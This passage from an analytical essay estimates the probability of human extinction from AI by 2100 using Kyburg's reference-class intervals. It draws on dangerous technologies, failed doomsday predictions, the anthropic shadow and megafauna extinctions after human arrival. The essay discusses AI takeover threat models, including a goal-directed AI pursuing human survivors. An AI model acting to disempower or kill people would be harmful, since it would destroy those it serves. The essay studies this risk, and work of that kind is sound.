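The prediction clearly qualifies, since people have made it, but not everyone who warns of extinction is predicting it. Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance at 10% to 20%, is warning that extinction might happen while expecting that it won't. Yampolskiy, at 99.99%, is predicting it, as is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher whose estimate the Cosmos Institute reports as roughly 95% to 100%. The same standard has to apply to past cases, or a count of failed prophecies will include warnings from people who only urged caution.

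AI also counts as a technology. Narayanan and Kapoor insist on this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet. Whether it is a *dangerous* technology depends on the definition. AI qualifies if the term covers any technology that well-informed people have publicly described as a threat to human survival. Hundreds of prominent people signed a statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Freitas-Groff thinks superhuman AI fits most obviously among past technologies, but he admits that any list of inventions that once seemed threatening is subjective.

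The species row is the doubtful one because it requires AI to be a newcomer more capable than humans. Impressive evidence for this appeared in late 2026. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Claude has since helped cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196*. A week later, Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026) covered a joint appeal by the US government and eight technology companies to change encryption methods rapidly, following recent advances in cryptography. Mowshowitz warned that AI will keep gaining abilities that nobody thought to list in advance.

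Some of the evidence against comes from the same newsletter. Mowshowitz found OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and kept using an Anthropic model for most work. In *AI #195* (Mowshowitz 2026), he thought that AI able to do all remote work, or to overthrow governments, might or might not arrive within a year. It had not arrived as of November 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan recounts telling a machine learning conference in July 2026 that the normal-technology view holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. Even the strongest version of the opposing view is about the future. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, states it as the claim that systems far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task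 are imminent.

AI already outperforms every human at some intellectual work, but we do not yet know that it is more capable than humans in the sense that humans are more capable than gorillas. Weakening the requirement to "more capable at some tasks" would admit AI to the reference class, but it would also change the class's extinction record, because almost every new species is better than the resident species at something, and most cause no extinctions.

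A second obstacle is that the record covers living newcomers, such as humans, rats and cats, and AI is not alive. One could widen the class to newcomers of any sort, which would include AI, but the known cases would no longer be a random sample of the class, because all of them are organisms. Widening the class therefore makes AI's membership easier to accept but the statistic harder to accept. The class of technologies has a milder version of the problem, since no earlier invention could make plans. I suspect this accounts for much of the force of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint. They are wrong that there are no classes, but a class broad enough to include AI beyond dispute may have a record drawn from only one part of it.

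Under Kyburg's rules, the species row therefore gives [0, 1] for now, like any other class whose statistics nobody accepts. It still has some use. Kyburg treated bodies of knowledge as hypothetical, so anyone can calculate the probability of S relative to present evidence plus the premise that humanity will meet a more capable newcomer before 2100. People who expect superintelligence should find that figure more relevant than Narayanan does, and they then disagree with him about a premise that future evidence can settle. The class will enter all at once, when the premise reaches the level required for acceptance, which is slightly awkward.

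### Reference class tennis

People have disputed whether such classes mean anything for more than twenty years. Forecasters call an estimate from the record of similar cases the *outside view*, and an estimate from the details of the case itself the *inside view*. In an email exchange in 2005, Yudkowsky said that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive, because no past situation was similar enough. The economist Robin Hanson (2005) answered in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that people had often predicted events they said were unlike anything before, and that one could count how many of those predictions came true. On Hanson's approach, calling AI extinction "an event like no other" puts it in a reference class. Yudkowsky replied that if a class isn't immediately obvious, nobody can make one up and call the result an outside view.

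Yudkowsky complained in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) that people play "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the class that favours the answer it already had, then tells the others to stop arguing because the outside view is known to work better. A commenter known as taw had dismissed an intelligence explosion by classing it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had allegedly come true 0% of the time. Hanson had classed it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which had sped up growth, and predicted an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky added a class of his own, which contained the origin of life and the beginning of human design.

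Yudkowsky accepted that forecasting from past cases works in some settings. Students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline finished one day before it, and had usually done so in the past, so their record was a better guide than their plans. He thought this was because the new case and the past ones are draws from "the same big barrel", and the new case differs from the past ones no more than they differ from each other. Self-improving AI and the invention of farming are not alike in this way. His condition is close to the random-sampling condition behind the intervals for classes with no events.

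Hanson objected in the comments that he had argued about the details at length and had not tried to halt anything. He thought the real issue was whether the concepts in a forecast, such as "intelligence" or "self-improving", had a good record of use.

Freitas-Groff replies to Yudkowsky that a reference class should start a conversation rather than end it. He finds the tennis objection informative but not very damaging. He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of their frequencies helps to show what range is reasonable, and that anyone can see which classes a high or low estimate must rely on. In his own results, AI looks more worrying the more weight one gives to what humans did to other animals.

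Kyburg's rules change the dispute over reference classes more than Freitas-Groff's reply does. Nobody chooses a class, because every class with an accepted membership and statistic must be considered, including the opponent's. Two conflicting classes with no other relation produce an interval that covers both statistics, so proposing a new class usually can't settle the dispute in its favor. Inside-view arguments still count, but only where they establish a membership, a statistic or an "if and only if" relation. Yudkowsky would probably find that too narrow, since he preferred weak and vague predictions from causal reasoning to any of the proposed classes.

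Kyburg had some sympathy for the other side, and warned against letting the many things we know about a friend's habits become "an excuse for guessing wildly" about whether the friend will be home tonight. But his rules do not treat competing reference classes equally. The strength rule favours the class with the narrowest interval, and a long list of failed prophecies like taw's has a very narrow one.

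## Classes with no catastrophe so far: dangerous technologies and past doom predictions

No technology has wiped out humanity, and no prediction that humanity would end by a stated date has come true. Kyburg's interval for each of these classes therefore starts at zero. At the 0.95 acceptance level, its upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of past cases, so 100 cases without extinction give roughly [0, 0.03]. Deciding what to count as a case is harder than the calculation and can change the upper limit by a factor of ten or more.

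### Counting dangerous technologies

Few people have tried to count the members of such a class. Beard and colleagues reviewed published estimates of existential risk, and every source they found on AI relied at least partly on someone's opinion. Freitas-Groff later went through a timeline of historic inventions and counted those for which he could tell a story ending in something like extinction, both individually and grouped into fairly distinct categories. For another figure, he estimated the share of today's emerging technologies that come with a plausible claim of extinction risk, and used it to work out how many past technologies would have looked equally dangerous to him.

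He turned each count into a probability with the formula 1/(2 + 2*n*), where *n* is the number of inventions that did not end humanity. His figure for categories is 4.5%, which implies an *n* of 10, and his figure for single inventions is 0.54%, which implies 91. The estimate from emerging technologies implies an *n* of about 7.5. The table sets his percentages beside newly calculated Kyburg intervals for the same counts.

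| What he counted | Implied number | Freitas-Groff's estimate | Kyburg's interval, 0.95 level | Kyburg's interval, 0.99 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories of threatening invention | 10 | 4.5% | [0, 0.26] | [0, 0.37] |
| Single threatening inventions | 91 | 0.5% | [0, 0.03] | [0, 0.05] |
| Number inferred from emerging technologies | 7.5 | 5.9% | [0, 0.33] | [0, 0.46] |

Freitas-Groff's percentages need a starting assumption, because ten survivals alone do not determine a rate. He used the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that spreads belief over every rate from 0 to 1, with extra weight near both ends. This is equivalent to starting the record with half an extinction and half a survival. After *n* survivals, the estimated chance of extinction is 0.5/(*n* + 1), which is 50% when there is no record.

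Another standard prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The estimate is then 1/(*n* + 2), or 8.3% for ten categories and 1.1% for 91 inventions, about double his figures. Someone who started out convinced that inventions almost never end a species would get an estimate far below 4.5%. Freitas-Groff concedes that the result depends heavily on the prior, and he expects it to be too high, partly because it ignores the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have survived. Kyburg's interval for ten categories needs no prior and contains all of these figures, but it is much less informative than 4.5% appears to be.

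Freitas-Groff's tables contain Kyburg's upper limits under another name. His "99th percentile" is 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*), the extinction rate at which a record of no extinctions in *n* categories would have had only a 1% chance of occurring. For ten categories it is 36.9%, the same as Kyburg's upper limit at the 0.99 level. The label is a little misleading, since the 99th percentile of Freitas-Groff's own Bayesian calculation would be about 28%.

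The figures above are for extinction within ten years of an invention. For fifty years, his figures imply 9 categories and 81 single inventions, presumably because he left out inventions less than fifty years old. The earlier definition of AI catastrophe allows 74 years, so the right counts would be slightly lower still. This hardly matters, because nine categories give [0, 0.28] instead of [0, 0.26].

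Which inventions belong in the class matters far more. AI is in it because well-informed people have publicly described it as a threat to human survival. Freitas-Groff used a much easier test, listing inventions he could imagine a story about, and his list of 91 must be far longer than a list of the inventions that experts of the time feared would end humanity. Nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and nanotechnology are the obvious candidates for the stricter list. If those were the only three, the interval would be [0, 0.63].

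### Counting failed predictions

Predictions of doom have a longer record. According to DW's *When Will the World End?* (2023), people have predicted the apocalypse almost 200 times in the past 2,000 years. If the number were exactly 200, Kyburg's interval would be [0, 0.015]. The largest count comes from the website Doomsday Scoreboard, which in January 2026 listed 278 failed predictions, 15 pending ones and two whose predicted period had already begun, according to Cyprus Mail's *All the usual culprits prophesying disaster with AI putting its oar in* (2026). With 278 failures, the interval is [0, 0.011].

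Many entries on the Scoreboard do not belong in the class because they do not predict human extinction. The most recent failure came from Joshua Mhlakela, a South African preacher who announced dates in the autumn of 2025 for the Rapture, when Christ is supposed to take true believers up to heaven. The two predictions whose period had begun are not about extinction either. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study that used a computer model of the world economy, projected that industrial output would peak around 2020 and population between 2025 and 2030, and that both would then decline. *The Fourth Turning*, a 1997 book by William Strauss and Neil Howe, predicted a crisis in the United States on the scale of the Civil War or the Great Depression. A sceptic about AI who counts these as failed predictions of the end of humanity overstates the number of such failures.

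The entries are not independent either. The American preacher Harold Camping announced six dates between 1994 and 2011. At least ten people, including a thirteenth-century theologian and a modern psychic, named the year 2000. Their predictions would all have come true if the world had ended that year, so together they are closer to one test than to ten.

If only 100 independent predictions of human extinction remained after pruning the list, the interval would be [0, 0.03], and with 50 it would be [0, 0.06]. A sceptic can therefore discard four fifths of the Scoreboard and still have a low upper limit.

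Separating religious predictions from scientific ones makes more difference. Most of the failures are religious, and a preacher who calculates the end of the world from scripture has no more information about AI, comets or viruses than anyone else. Scientists have rarely given a date for human extinction. One who did is Guy McPherson, an emeritus professor of ecology at the University of Arizona, who said in 2018 that climate change would drive humans extinct by 2026. According to Cyprus Mail, even people very alarmed about the climate find this exaggerated. In early December 2025, less than four weeks remained before his deadline.

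The physicist Heinz von Foerster is a doubtful case. In 1960 he published a calculation in which the human population became infinite on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, but his curve showed what would happen if past growth continued, and an infinite population is impossible, so it is hard to read this as a forecast. The French astronomer Camille Flammarion is doubtful too. Lists of failed doomsdays include his remark that gas from Halley's Comet might possibly snuff out all life in 1910, which is a warning rather than a prediction. A generous count of scientific predictions might reach five, and five failures give [0, 0.45].

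### Specialists who worry about their own work

Some people who warn about AI also build it, which distinguishes them from McPherson and Mhlakela. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* collects five examples of scientists who faced that question, and describes the situation as one humanity has little experience with. In the best-known case, physicists on the American atomic bomb project calculated before the first test whether an explosion could set the atmosphere on fire, and concluded that it could not.

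None of these five projects ended the world, so the class of specialists who worry about their own research has the interval [0, 0.45]. Many readers will feel that this class suits AI better than a list made up largely of preachers. But it has no effect under Kyburg's rules, because the strength rule discards [0, 0.45] in favour of [0, 0.011]. When neither of two classes contains a catastrophe, the rules always favour the larger one, however little its members resemble the new case.

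One catastrophe among the five research projects would change this. Suppose the five projects are part of the list of 278, and one of them had ended the world but left a survivor to record it. One event in five cases gives an interval of roughly [0.005, 0.72], and one in 278 gives roughly [0.0001, 0.02]. These intervals conflict, so specificity would drop the long list, and the upper limit would rise from about 1% to 72%. But nobody would survive an extinction to record it, so no human could make the one observation that would make the specialists' record count.

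Kyburg's defence of the strength rule is weaker here than it was for insurance. An insurer who lacks data on women of fifty in Rochester has no particular reason to think they die at an unusual rate. We do have reasons to expect a physicist's worry about physics to be better evidence than a prophet's dream. But those reasons don't include any frequencies of extinction, so Kyburg's rules can't take them into account.

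### Finer counting without new evidence

Freitas-Groff's two main counts of technologies, 10 and 91, raise a similar difficulty. The strength rule favours the count of 91, which gives the interval [0, 0.03]. But the larger count adds no evidence about the danger of technology, because it only divides the same history into smaller pieces. Dividing each invention into ten components would give 910 cases and an upper limit of 0.003, and still finer divisions could push the limit arbitrarily close to zero.

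One answer is that the smaller pieces are not independent. With 91 inventions in ten categories, those in the same category probably resemble one another, as successive designs of nuclear warhead do. If the members of each category were either all safe or all deadly, the 91 inventions would amount to only ten pieces of evidence. The formula behind the bound requires independent cases, so it would not apply to the longer list.

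There is a second answer that works even if all 91 inventions are independent. AI between now and 2100 is not one invention in the sense in which Freitas-Groff counted 91 of them. It will include a great many separate inventions, and a catastrophe from any of them would count. After *n* cases without an event, the upper limit for at least one event among the next *m* cases is

1 − 0.05^(*m*/*n*)

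at the 0.95 level. If AI is as large as an average category, *m* is 9.1 and *n* is 91, which gives 1 − 0.05^0.1, or 0.26. This is the same limit that the ten categories gave. The unit drops out as long as we measure the past and the new case with the same one.

The remaining question is how much variety AI will contain. Someone who expects as much as in three ordinary categories should raise *m*/*n* to 0.3, which makes the upper limit 0.59. This choice at least depends on a claim about AI, whereas the choice between 10 and 91 depended on how to count past cases.

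Kyburg could get the same result from his equivalence principle. "This invention causes human extinction" and "AI causes human extinction by 2100" are true or false together only if the invention covers everything that AI does until then. A single entry on the list of 91 covers too little for that, so the interval [0, 0.03] is not a candidate for the probability of AI catastrophe. The candidate from the technologies is [0, 0.26], if one accepts Freitas-Groff's loose test for what counts as threatening.

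### The record of AI itself

People have also built and run a very large number of AI systems, and none has killed everybody. Suppose, for illustration, that there have been a million. The interval is then [0, 0.000003], which lies inside every other interval in this section, so the strength rule selects it. By this reasoning, we can ignore the classes of dangerous technologies and past doom predictions.

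Part of the trouble is again the unit. The interval is for one system, but an AI catastrophe could come from any system built before 2100. If people build another million, *m*/*n* is 1 and the upper limit is 0.95. The limit would be the same for a billion past systems and a billion future ones. A million harmless systems amount to a single observation of one stretch of AI's history without a catastrophe, which is almost no evidence.

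Freitas-Groff met this problem when he searched reported AI incidents for critical ones, meaning those that killed or nearly killed many people or seriously disrupted a country or the world. About 1 in 2,900 of all AI companies since 1982 had a critical incident on record, compared with 1 in 9 major AI companies. The choice between these groups mattered much less when he estimated the chance of at least one critical incident if history ran again with the same number of companies. That chance was 99% for all companies and 65% for the major ones.

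Counting in groups does not fix the other problem with this class, which is that later systems will be more capable than earlier ones. Freitas-Groff therefore expects any estimate from current systems to be too low, and he thinks we can learn very little about extinction from the class. Kyburg's rules cannot use this objection directly, because a class of "systems more capable than any human" would have no members so far and an interval of [0, 1], which the strength rule ignores.

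The objection has to come earlier, when somebody decides whether to accept the bound. The bound assumes that past systems are a random sample of all AI systems up to 2100, but they are the earliest ones, and developers have worked to make each generation more powerful than the last. Nobody who knows this should accept the sampling assumption, and without it the million harmless systems give no informative interval.

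This seems right, but it is awkward for a follower of Kyburg to say. Past inventions are not a random sample of inventions either, and the later ones have tended to be more destructive. Anyone who keeps the record of technologies but throws out the record of AI systems must judge that the departure from random sampling is tolerable for technologies but not for AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar judgment when they dismiss a reference class because its members are too unlike the new case.

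### Warnings that people heeded

A prediction of disaster can fail because it was foolish or because people acted on it. In the late 1990s, many experts warned that computers would malfunction when the year 2000 began. Companies and governments spent years repairing software, and very little went wrong. Under the Scoreboard's method, this would count as another failed prediction of doom.

The problem affects scientific warnings far more than religious ones, since nobody attributes the failure of religious prophecies to precautions. It also affects the class of dangerous technologies. Nuclear-armed states have adopted treaties, safety devices and direct telephone lines, so the clean record of nuclear weapons is a record of weapons managed with these precautions.

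The record of ten categories may understate the danger of a technology without precautions. If precautions prevent a share *h* of the extinctions that would otherwise occur, and the rate with precautions is at most 0.26, then the rate without them is at most 0.26/(1 − *h*). This limit is 0.52 if precautions prevent half of the extinctions. If they prevent nine in ten, it exceeds 1, so the record places no limit on the danger without precautions.

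None of this undermines the interval for AI catastrophe itself, because that event depends on what people actually do, including any precautions they take. Beard and colleagues likewise read most estimates of existential risk as assuming that people will keep reducing risks about as much as they do now. The interval applies to AI if people treat it with roughly the care they gave past threats. The clean record is no reason to take less care, since that would remove one of the conditions under which the record came about.

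### What survivors cannot record

The astronomer Carl Sagan, whom Beard and colleagues quote, said that predictions of apocalypse are "not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". If a technology had ended humanity in 1950, nobody would be counting technologies today, so the historical record cannot include such an event. Researchers call this gap the "anthropic shadow", and Beard and colleagues say that most work based on historical frequencies ignores it.

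The anthropic shadow threatens the reasoning behind every interval in this section. The bound relied on a statistician whose reports are true at least 95% of the time, counting the trivially true reports ("the rate is at most 1") that she makes after an event. If the event is human extinction, she never makes those reports. Every report that anyone hears then puts the rate below the same low limit, so the reports are either all true or all false.

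Kyburg could repeat his answer to the similar complaint about ordinary samples, that a narrower class with the interval [0, 1] cannot displace an informative one. This answer is less convincing for extinction because the 95% comes partly from reports that nobody could ever give, whereas a statistician sampling coins or valves will sometimes make the other reports.

It is hard to settle whether a clean record is evidence at all. Suppose a man survives ten rounds of Russian roulette with a six-chambered revolver, spinning the cylinder each time, without knowing how many bullets it holds. He could not have examined his record if he had died, yet it gives him excellent evidence about the gun. His chance of surviving ten rounds was 16% with one bullet and about 1 in 1,000 with three.

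Now suppose that a million people play, all with identical revolvers, and a journalist interviews one of the survivors. Even with three bullets in each gun, about a thousand people would survive. The journalist would find a survivor to interview either way, so she learns nothing about the guns from the interview.

The dispute about the anthropic shadow is partly about how many civilisations have faced such technologies. If humanity is the only one, its survival so far is evidence that the danger was modest. If there are countless others and all face much the same danger, some would survive however great it was, and only the survivors could ask the question. Some philosophers would still count one's own survival as evidence in that case, and others would not. Nobody knows how many civilisations there are, so it seems wrong to treat the clean record as either worthless or as informative as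 a record of coin tosses.

Freitas-Groff replies that the effect is small for human-made dangers. Survivors may badly underestimate natural hazards that have long threatened humanity, but nuclear weapons and engineered organisms are too recent for much selection to have occurred. This is a good reply if the yearly risk was low. At 0.1% a year since 1945, humanity had a 92% chance of reaching 2026, so there is hardly any anthropic shadow. At 1% a year the chance was only 44%, yet survivors would see the same record without a catastrophe. The short history is therefore reassuring only to people who already think the yearly risk was small.

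### Near misses and smaller catastrophes

A better response is to look for evidence that extinction would not have destroyed. One source is near misses, which the researcher Gordon Woo proposed including in estimates of the chance of rare disasters, as Beard and colleagues describe. In their example, asteroids of a certain size strike the Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year, and the records go back 100 years. The chance that the records contain no strike is about two in three, so an analyst who counted only strikes would probably conclude that the risk was zero. Counting asteroids that passed close by would give a better estimate.

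Other researchers have used near misses to study nuclear war. Martin Hellman multiplied the probabilities of four successive steps from a crisis like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis to a full nuclear war. The method requires a judgment about how close each near miss came to war, and Hellman acknowledged choosing evidence that would keep him from seeming alarmist. It is not clear that any event involving AI has yet come close enough to human extinction to count as a near miss.

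The other source is catastrophes that leave survivors. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, and finds 11 since 1500, or about 2% a year. For events that kill 10%, the rate is 0.2% a year, or about one in five centuries. Plagues and wars of that size leave plenty of people to write about them, so the anthropic shadow has little effect on this record.

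The following calculations from these rates are new. If the rate of 0.2% a year continues, the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by the end of 2100 is about 14%. Kyburg would want an interval, and one event in roughly 520 years, with each year treated as an independent case, gives about [0.004, 0.55] for the 74 years. Humanity cannot die out by 2100 without at least one decade in which a tenth of the population dies, so extinction can't be more probable than such a decade, and 0.55 is also an upper limit for AI catastrophe. Even people who reject clean records because of the anthropic shadow have some limit below 1 if they treat the coming decades as similar to the last five centuries, though anyone who expects superintelligent AI would find that assumption hard to accept.

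Getting a lower figure requires extrapolation. The rate fell tenfold when the threshold rose from 1% of humanity to 10%. If it fell tenfold again between 10% and everybody, the rate of extinction from all causes would be 0.02% a year, or about 1.5% by 2100. But nobody has observed an event in that range, and killing the last thousand people may be much harder than the pattern implies.

When researchers extrapolate from smaller events, the curve they choose to fit can determine the result. Freitas-Groff includes estimates for biological weapons that use a power law, a curve on which very large events are rare but not negligible. Under a power law, about 1 in 90,000 acts of bioterrorism would kill eight billion people. He also fitted several curves to the AI incidents recorded by 2023, fewer than ten of which had killed anybody by a strict count. The estimated yearly chance of eight billion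 deaths was effectively zero with a normal or lognormal curve, but as high as 1 in 10,000 with a power law. None of the curves passed a test of fit, and he warned readers not to trust any of these numbers.

Beard and colleagues rate this kind of extrapolation low on rigour, partly because it breaks down when the process behind the events changes abruptly. They cite a comparison of two estimates for severe solar storms, after which one researcher could say only that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely". Many of Kyburg's intervals are similarly wide.

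An AI that set out to kill everyone would be such a change. Epidemics and famines die down when the survivors are few, scattered or immune, and they don't seek out the people who remain. Freitas-Groff gives this as the main reason to think that the record of other threats understates the danger from AI, because an agent with goals can keep pursuing survivors when an accidental threat would die down. Human hunters have driven other animals to extinction this way, and those extinctions could be recorded because the hunters survived.

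## Species displaced by more capable newcomers

No technology has caused human extinction and no prophecy of it has come true, but many species have died out, and humans probably killed off a large share of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument from this history to AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains, so the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. If machines surpassed humans in general intelligence, humanity's fate would depend on the machines in the same way.

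Bostrom's conclusion is about control. Gorillas have lost control of their future but have not died out, so their case alone is no evidence that AI would cause human extinction. For evidence of that, we need to know what share of species in the gorillas' position soon died out because of the newcomer.

Freitas-Groff gives this class more weight than any other, and it is perhaps the only one where he has no strong view on whether the figures are too high or too low for AI. AI does not yet clearly count as a more capable newcomer, so the intervals below assume that humanity will meet one before 2100. They are new calculations except where a source is cited.

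### How many species died out

In *Megafauna Biomass Tradeoff as a Driver of Quaternary and Future Extinctions* (2008), the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky counted species of megafauna, which are mammals that weigh at least 44 kg. More than 350 such species were alive before the losses began about 50,000 years ago. More than 178 died out, most of them by 7,000 years ago, and about 183 remain. Half of the species and two thirds of the genera (groups of closely related species) were lost.

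Freitas-Groff's 50% and 67% match these figures, but his description of the extinctions differs slightly from Barnosky's. He calls the percentages the share that went extinct "shortly after the arrival of humans" and dates the losses from 38,050 BCE. Barnosky's losses start about 10,000 years earlier, and some happened long after humans arrived. In South America, people were present by 14,600 years ago, but large animals began to die out only about 11,000 years ago, and some ground sloths and sabre-toothed cats survived until about 8,000 years ago.

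If we treat Barnosky's 361 species as a random sample of species that meet a more capable newcomer, Kyburg's interval at the 0.95 level is [0.44, 0.55].

Freitas-Groff also uses two lower figures. For large and medium-sized mammals together, he gives a loss of 34%, which he took from Wikipedia and a 1997 book. For island birds, he relies on a 2004 study of introduced mammals by Blackburn and others. He estimates that each introduced predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, and that introduced plant-eaters did not raise it at all. A rat or a cat has abilities that were new to island birds, but it is not more capable in general. The rate for large mammals that met humans is more than eighty times higher, so the base rate depends heavily on what "more capable" means.

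### Did people cause the losses?

A species has the target property only if it died out because of the newcomer, so species that the climate would have killed anyway don't count. The last ice age peaked and ended during the same period as the extinctions, and researchers have argued about what caused them for over 200 years.

Recent evidence mostly points to people as the cause of the late-Quaternary extinctions of large animals. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues reviewed it (*The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, 2024) and found little support for any major influence of climate. Large mammals had survived earlier ice ages that were at least as severe. The extinctions happened at different times in different places, and where no earlier human species had lived, the well-dated ones always fall around or after the arrival of *Homo sapiens*. Sandom, Faurby and colleagues had compared losses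 country by country (*Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, 2014) and found a similar link to human history. Bergman and colleagues used the genomes of 139 surviving species to reconstruct their past numbers (*Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, 2023). More than 90% had declined sharply, and human expansion explained the declines better than climate did.

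These three works share authors, so they are not independent confirmations. *Destructive by nature?* (2025) cites two recent studies that used sophisticated models and reached opposite conclusions. Stewart and colleagues blamed the climate, while Lemoine, a co-author of the 2024 review, blamed people. In *Coupled climate-human drivers of Late Quaternary megafaunal decline*, Venugopal, Timmermann and colleagues (2026) found a role for both. In their model, a harsh climate favoured the decline, and the spread of modern humans was crucial in driving mammoths, mastodons and giant sloths to extinction.

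Direct evidence of hunting is weakest in Australia, which suffered the worst losses. Svenning and colleagues report no kill sites there. *Australia's First Peoples* (2025) withdrew one piece of evidence, a cut on the shin bone of an extinct kangaroo. It concludes that somebody made the cut after the bone had dried out or fossilized, perhaps while collecting fossils.

If climate and hunters both contributed to the extinctions, only the losses that would have happened without people have to be removed from the count. A species that would have survived the climate without hunters died out because of the newcomer, even if the climate had already weakened it. If people were necessary for at least half of the extinctions, the lower limit falls by half and the interval becomes [0.22, 0.55]. The figure of one half is a judgment about rival models, and no frequency supports it. The calculations below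 omit this correction, so their lower limits are probably somewhat too high.

### Which animals humanity resembles

The reference class could also be all mammals, of which Barnosky puts the number of known species at 4,629. Small mammals on the continents hardly suffered, so if we count only his 178 large-mammal losses among roughly 4,800 species, the rate is under 4% and the interval is [0.03, 0.04]. This conflicts with the interval for large mammals, [0.44, 0.55]. Large mammals are a subset of mammals, so the specificity rule drops the lower interval. Humanity's probability of extinction is therefore more than ten times higher because the average person weighs 67 kg, which is above the 44 kg cut-off for large mammals.

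The cut-off is partly justified because heavier animals died out more often. Among plant-eaters that weighed a tonne or more, 46 of 57 species went extinct. Large animals reproduce slowly, so even modest hunting can reduce their numbers, and humans also reproduce slowly. But humans are near the bottom of Barnosky's weight range, so the extinction rate among animals of roughly our size was probably below one half. With counts for that narrower band, we could apply specificity again.

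Considering genera as well as species raises the upper end of the interval. *Homo sapiens* is the only living species in its genus, so humanity dies out if and only if the genus *Homo* does. The equivalence principle therefore makes the rate for genera a candidate too. Barnosky's count of 101 genera lost out of about 151 gives [0.59, 0.74], which conflicts with the interval for species. Neither class is a subset of the other, so the probability is the cover of the two intervals, [0.44, 0.74]. The two rates are easy to confuse, and in 2025 Our World in Data added a clarification about them to *Did humans cause the Quaternary megafauna extinction?* (2022). The rate among species that had no close relatives left would suit humanity better than either of these rates.

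The losses also differed greatly between continents. The next table uses Barnosky's counts of genera, which include genera that died out on one continent but survived on another. The intervals treat each genus as an independent case.

| Continent | Genera of large mammals | Genera lost | Share lost | Interval, 0.95 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 16 | 14 | 88% | [0.62, 0.98] |
| South America | 60 | 50 | 83% | [0.71, 0.92] |
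| North America | 47 | 34 | 72% | [0.57, 0.84] |
| Eurasia | 26 | 9 | 35% | [0.17, 0.56] |
| Africa | 48 | 10 | 21% | [0.10, 0.35] |

Humanity lives on all of these continents, so its location does not put it in any one row, but the reason for the differences might matter. Svenning and colleagues find the worst losses where *Homo sapiens* was the first human species to arrive, and milder ones in Africa and southern Asia, where animals had long lived beside our ancestors. One hypothesis is that those animals had time to adapt as human hunting slowly intensified. Another is that the most vulnerable species there had already died out.

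If the novelty of the newcomer is what counts, it is unclear which row is closest to our situation with AI. Nobody has dealt with anything more intelligent than a person, so people have had no more practice than the giant wombats of Australia had with humans. But people are living beside AI systems as those systems gradually improve, just as African elephants lived beside our ancestors as they gradually became better hunters. The elephants had hundreds of thousands of years to adapt and people have had a few decades, though people learn far faster than elephants evolve.

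Both comparisons seem reasonable, but neither is likely to reach a 0.95 acceptance level. As long as neither does, we ignore the continents and keep the intervals for all large mammals. Somebody who accepted both comparisons would need an interval covering both Africa's and Australia's, [0.10, 0.98], so adding relevant detail would have made the answer almost useless.

Africa's figure also needs care, because it covers losses from any cause. A 2026 study of 3,327 fossil records, described in SciTechDaily's *Africa’s Giant Herbivores Were Disappearing Millions of Years Before Humans* (2026), attributes the long decline of the continent's largest plant-eaters to the slow rate at which new species appeared. The decline began millions of years before people had the technology to hunt such animals, so the share of African genera that people destroyed may be well below 21%.

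Some species that survived may still have declined. Barkai (2026), in *Prey size and putatively fat-rich prey decline*, studied the remains of hunted animals from 28 sites in southern Africa, where most large mammals survived. Animals above 296 kg supplied 84% to 89% of the meat and other body mass in the older periods but only 53% in the Later Stone Age. Overhunting is one possible explanation, but the comparison is less secure because the older sites are mostly on the coast and the later ones mostly inland.

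The closest class would be other human species that met *Homo sapiens*. The Neanderthals did, and they are extinct, although researchers dispute the cause and many living people carry some of their DNA. Suppose, for illustration, that three such species met our ancestors and all three died out because of them. The interval would be [0.37, 1]. This contains the interval for large mammals, [0.44, 0.55], so under the strength rule we would discard it and keep the one for large mammals. Three extinctions in three cases among our nearest relatives would then not affect the result, which is hard to defend.

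### Residents and arrivals

All 361 large mammal species in Barnosky's count met the same newcomer, humans. We can learn a lot about humans from what happened to these species but very little about other newcomers, just as a trial of one drug in 361 patients would teach us little about a different drug. AI would be a different newcomer, so we also need to know how often newcomers are as destructive as humans were.

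Freitas-Groff tries to account for this by counting the eight living species of great ape as intelligent newcomers. To his knowledge, only ours has caused widespread extinctions. One case in eight gives Kyburg's interval [0.003, 0.53] at the 0.95 level. The unit is now the arriving species, and the target property is causing a mass extinction.

Freitas-Groff also divides the 50% of large species that died out by eight, which gives 6.25%. This is the average share of large species that a great ape species destroyed, counting seven of the eight ape species as zero and one as 50%. It is also the chance that a randomly chosen large species would die out because of a randomly chosen great ape species. The one in eight is the relevant figure for whether a newcomer will be destructive, and the 50% is the relevant figure for what happens to residents after a destructive newcomer has arrived.

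AI could cause a mass extinction that humanity survived, so [0.003, 0.53] is not a candidate for the probability of human extinction. For that, the newcomer has to be destructive and humanity has to be among its victims. The limits for both steps can be multiplied, using the class of pairs made up of a newcomer and a resident:

- Lower limit: 0.003 × 0.44 = 0.001
- Upper limit: 0.53 × 0.55 = 0.29

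The resulting interval, [0.001, 0.29], contains 6.25%, but a record with a single destructive ape can't support a figure that exact.

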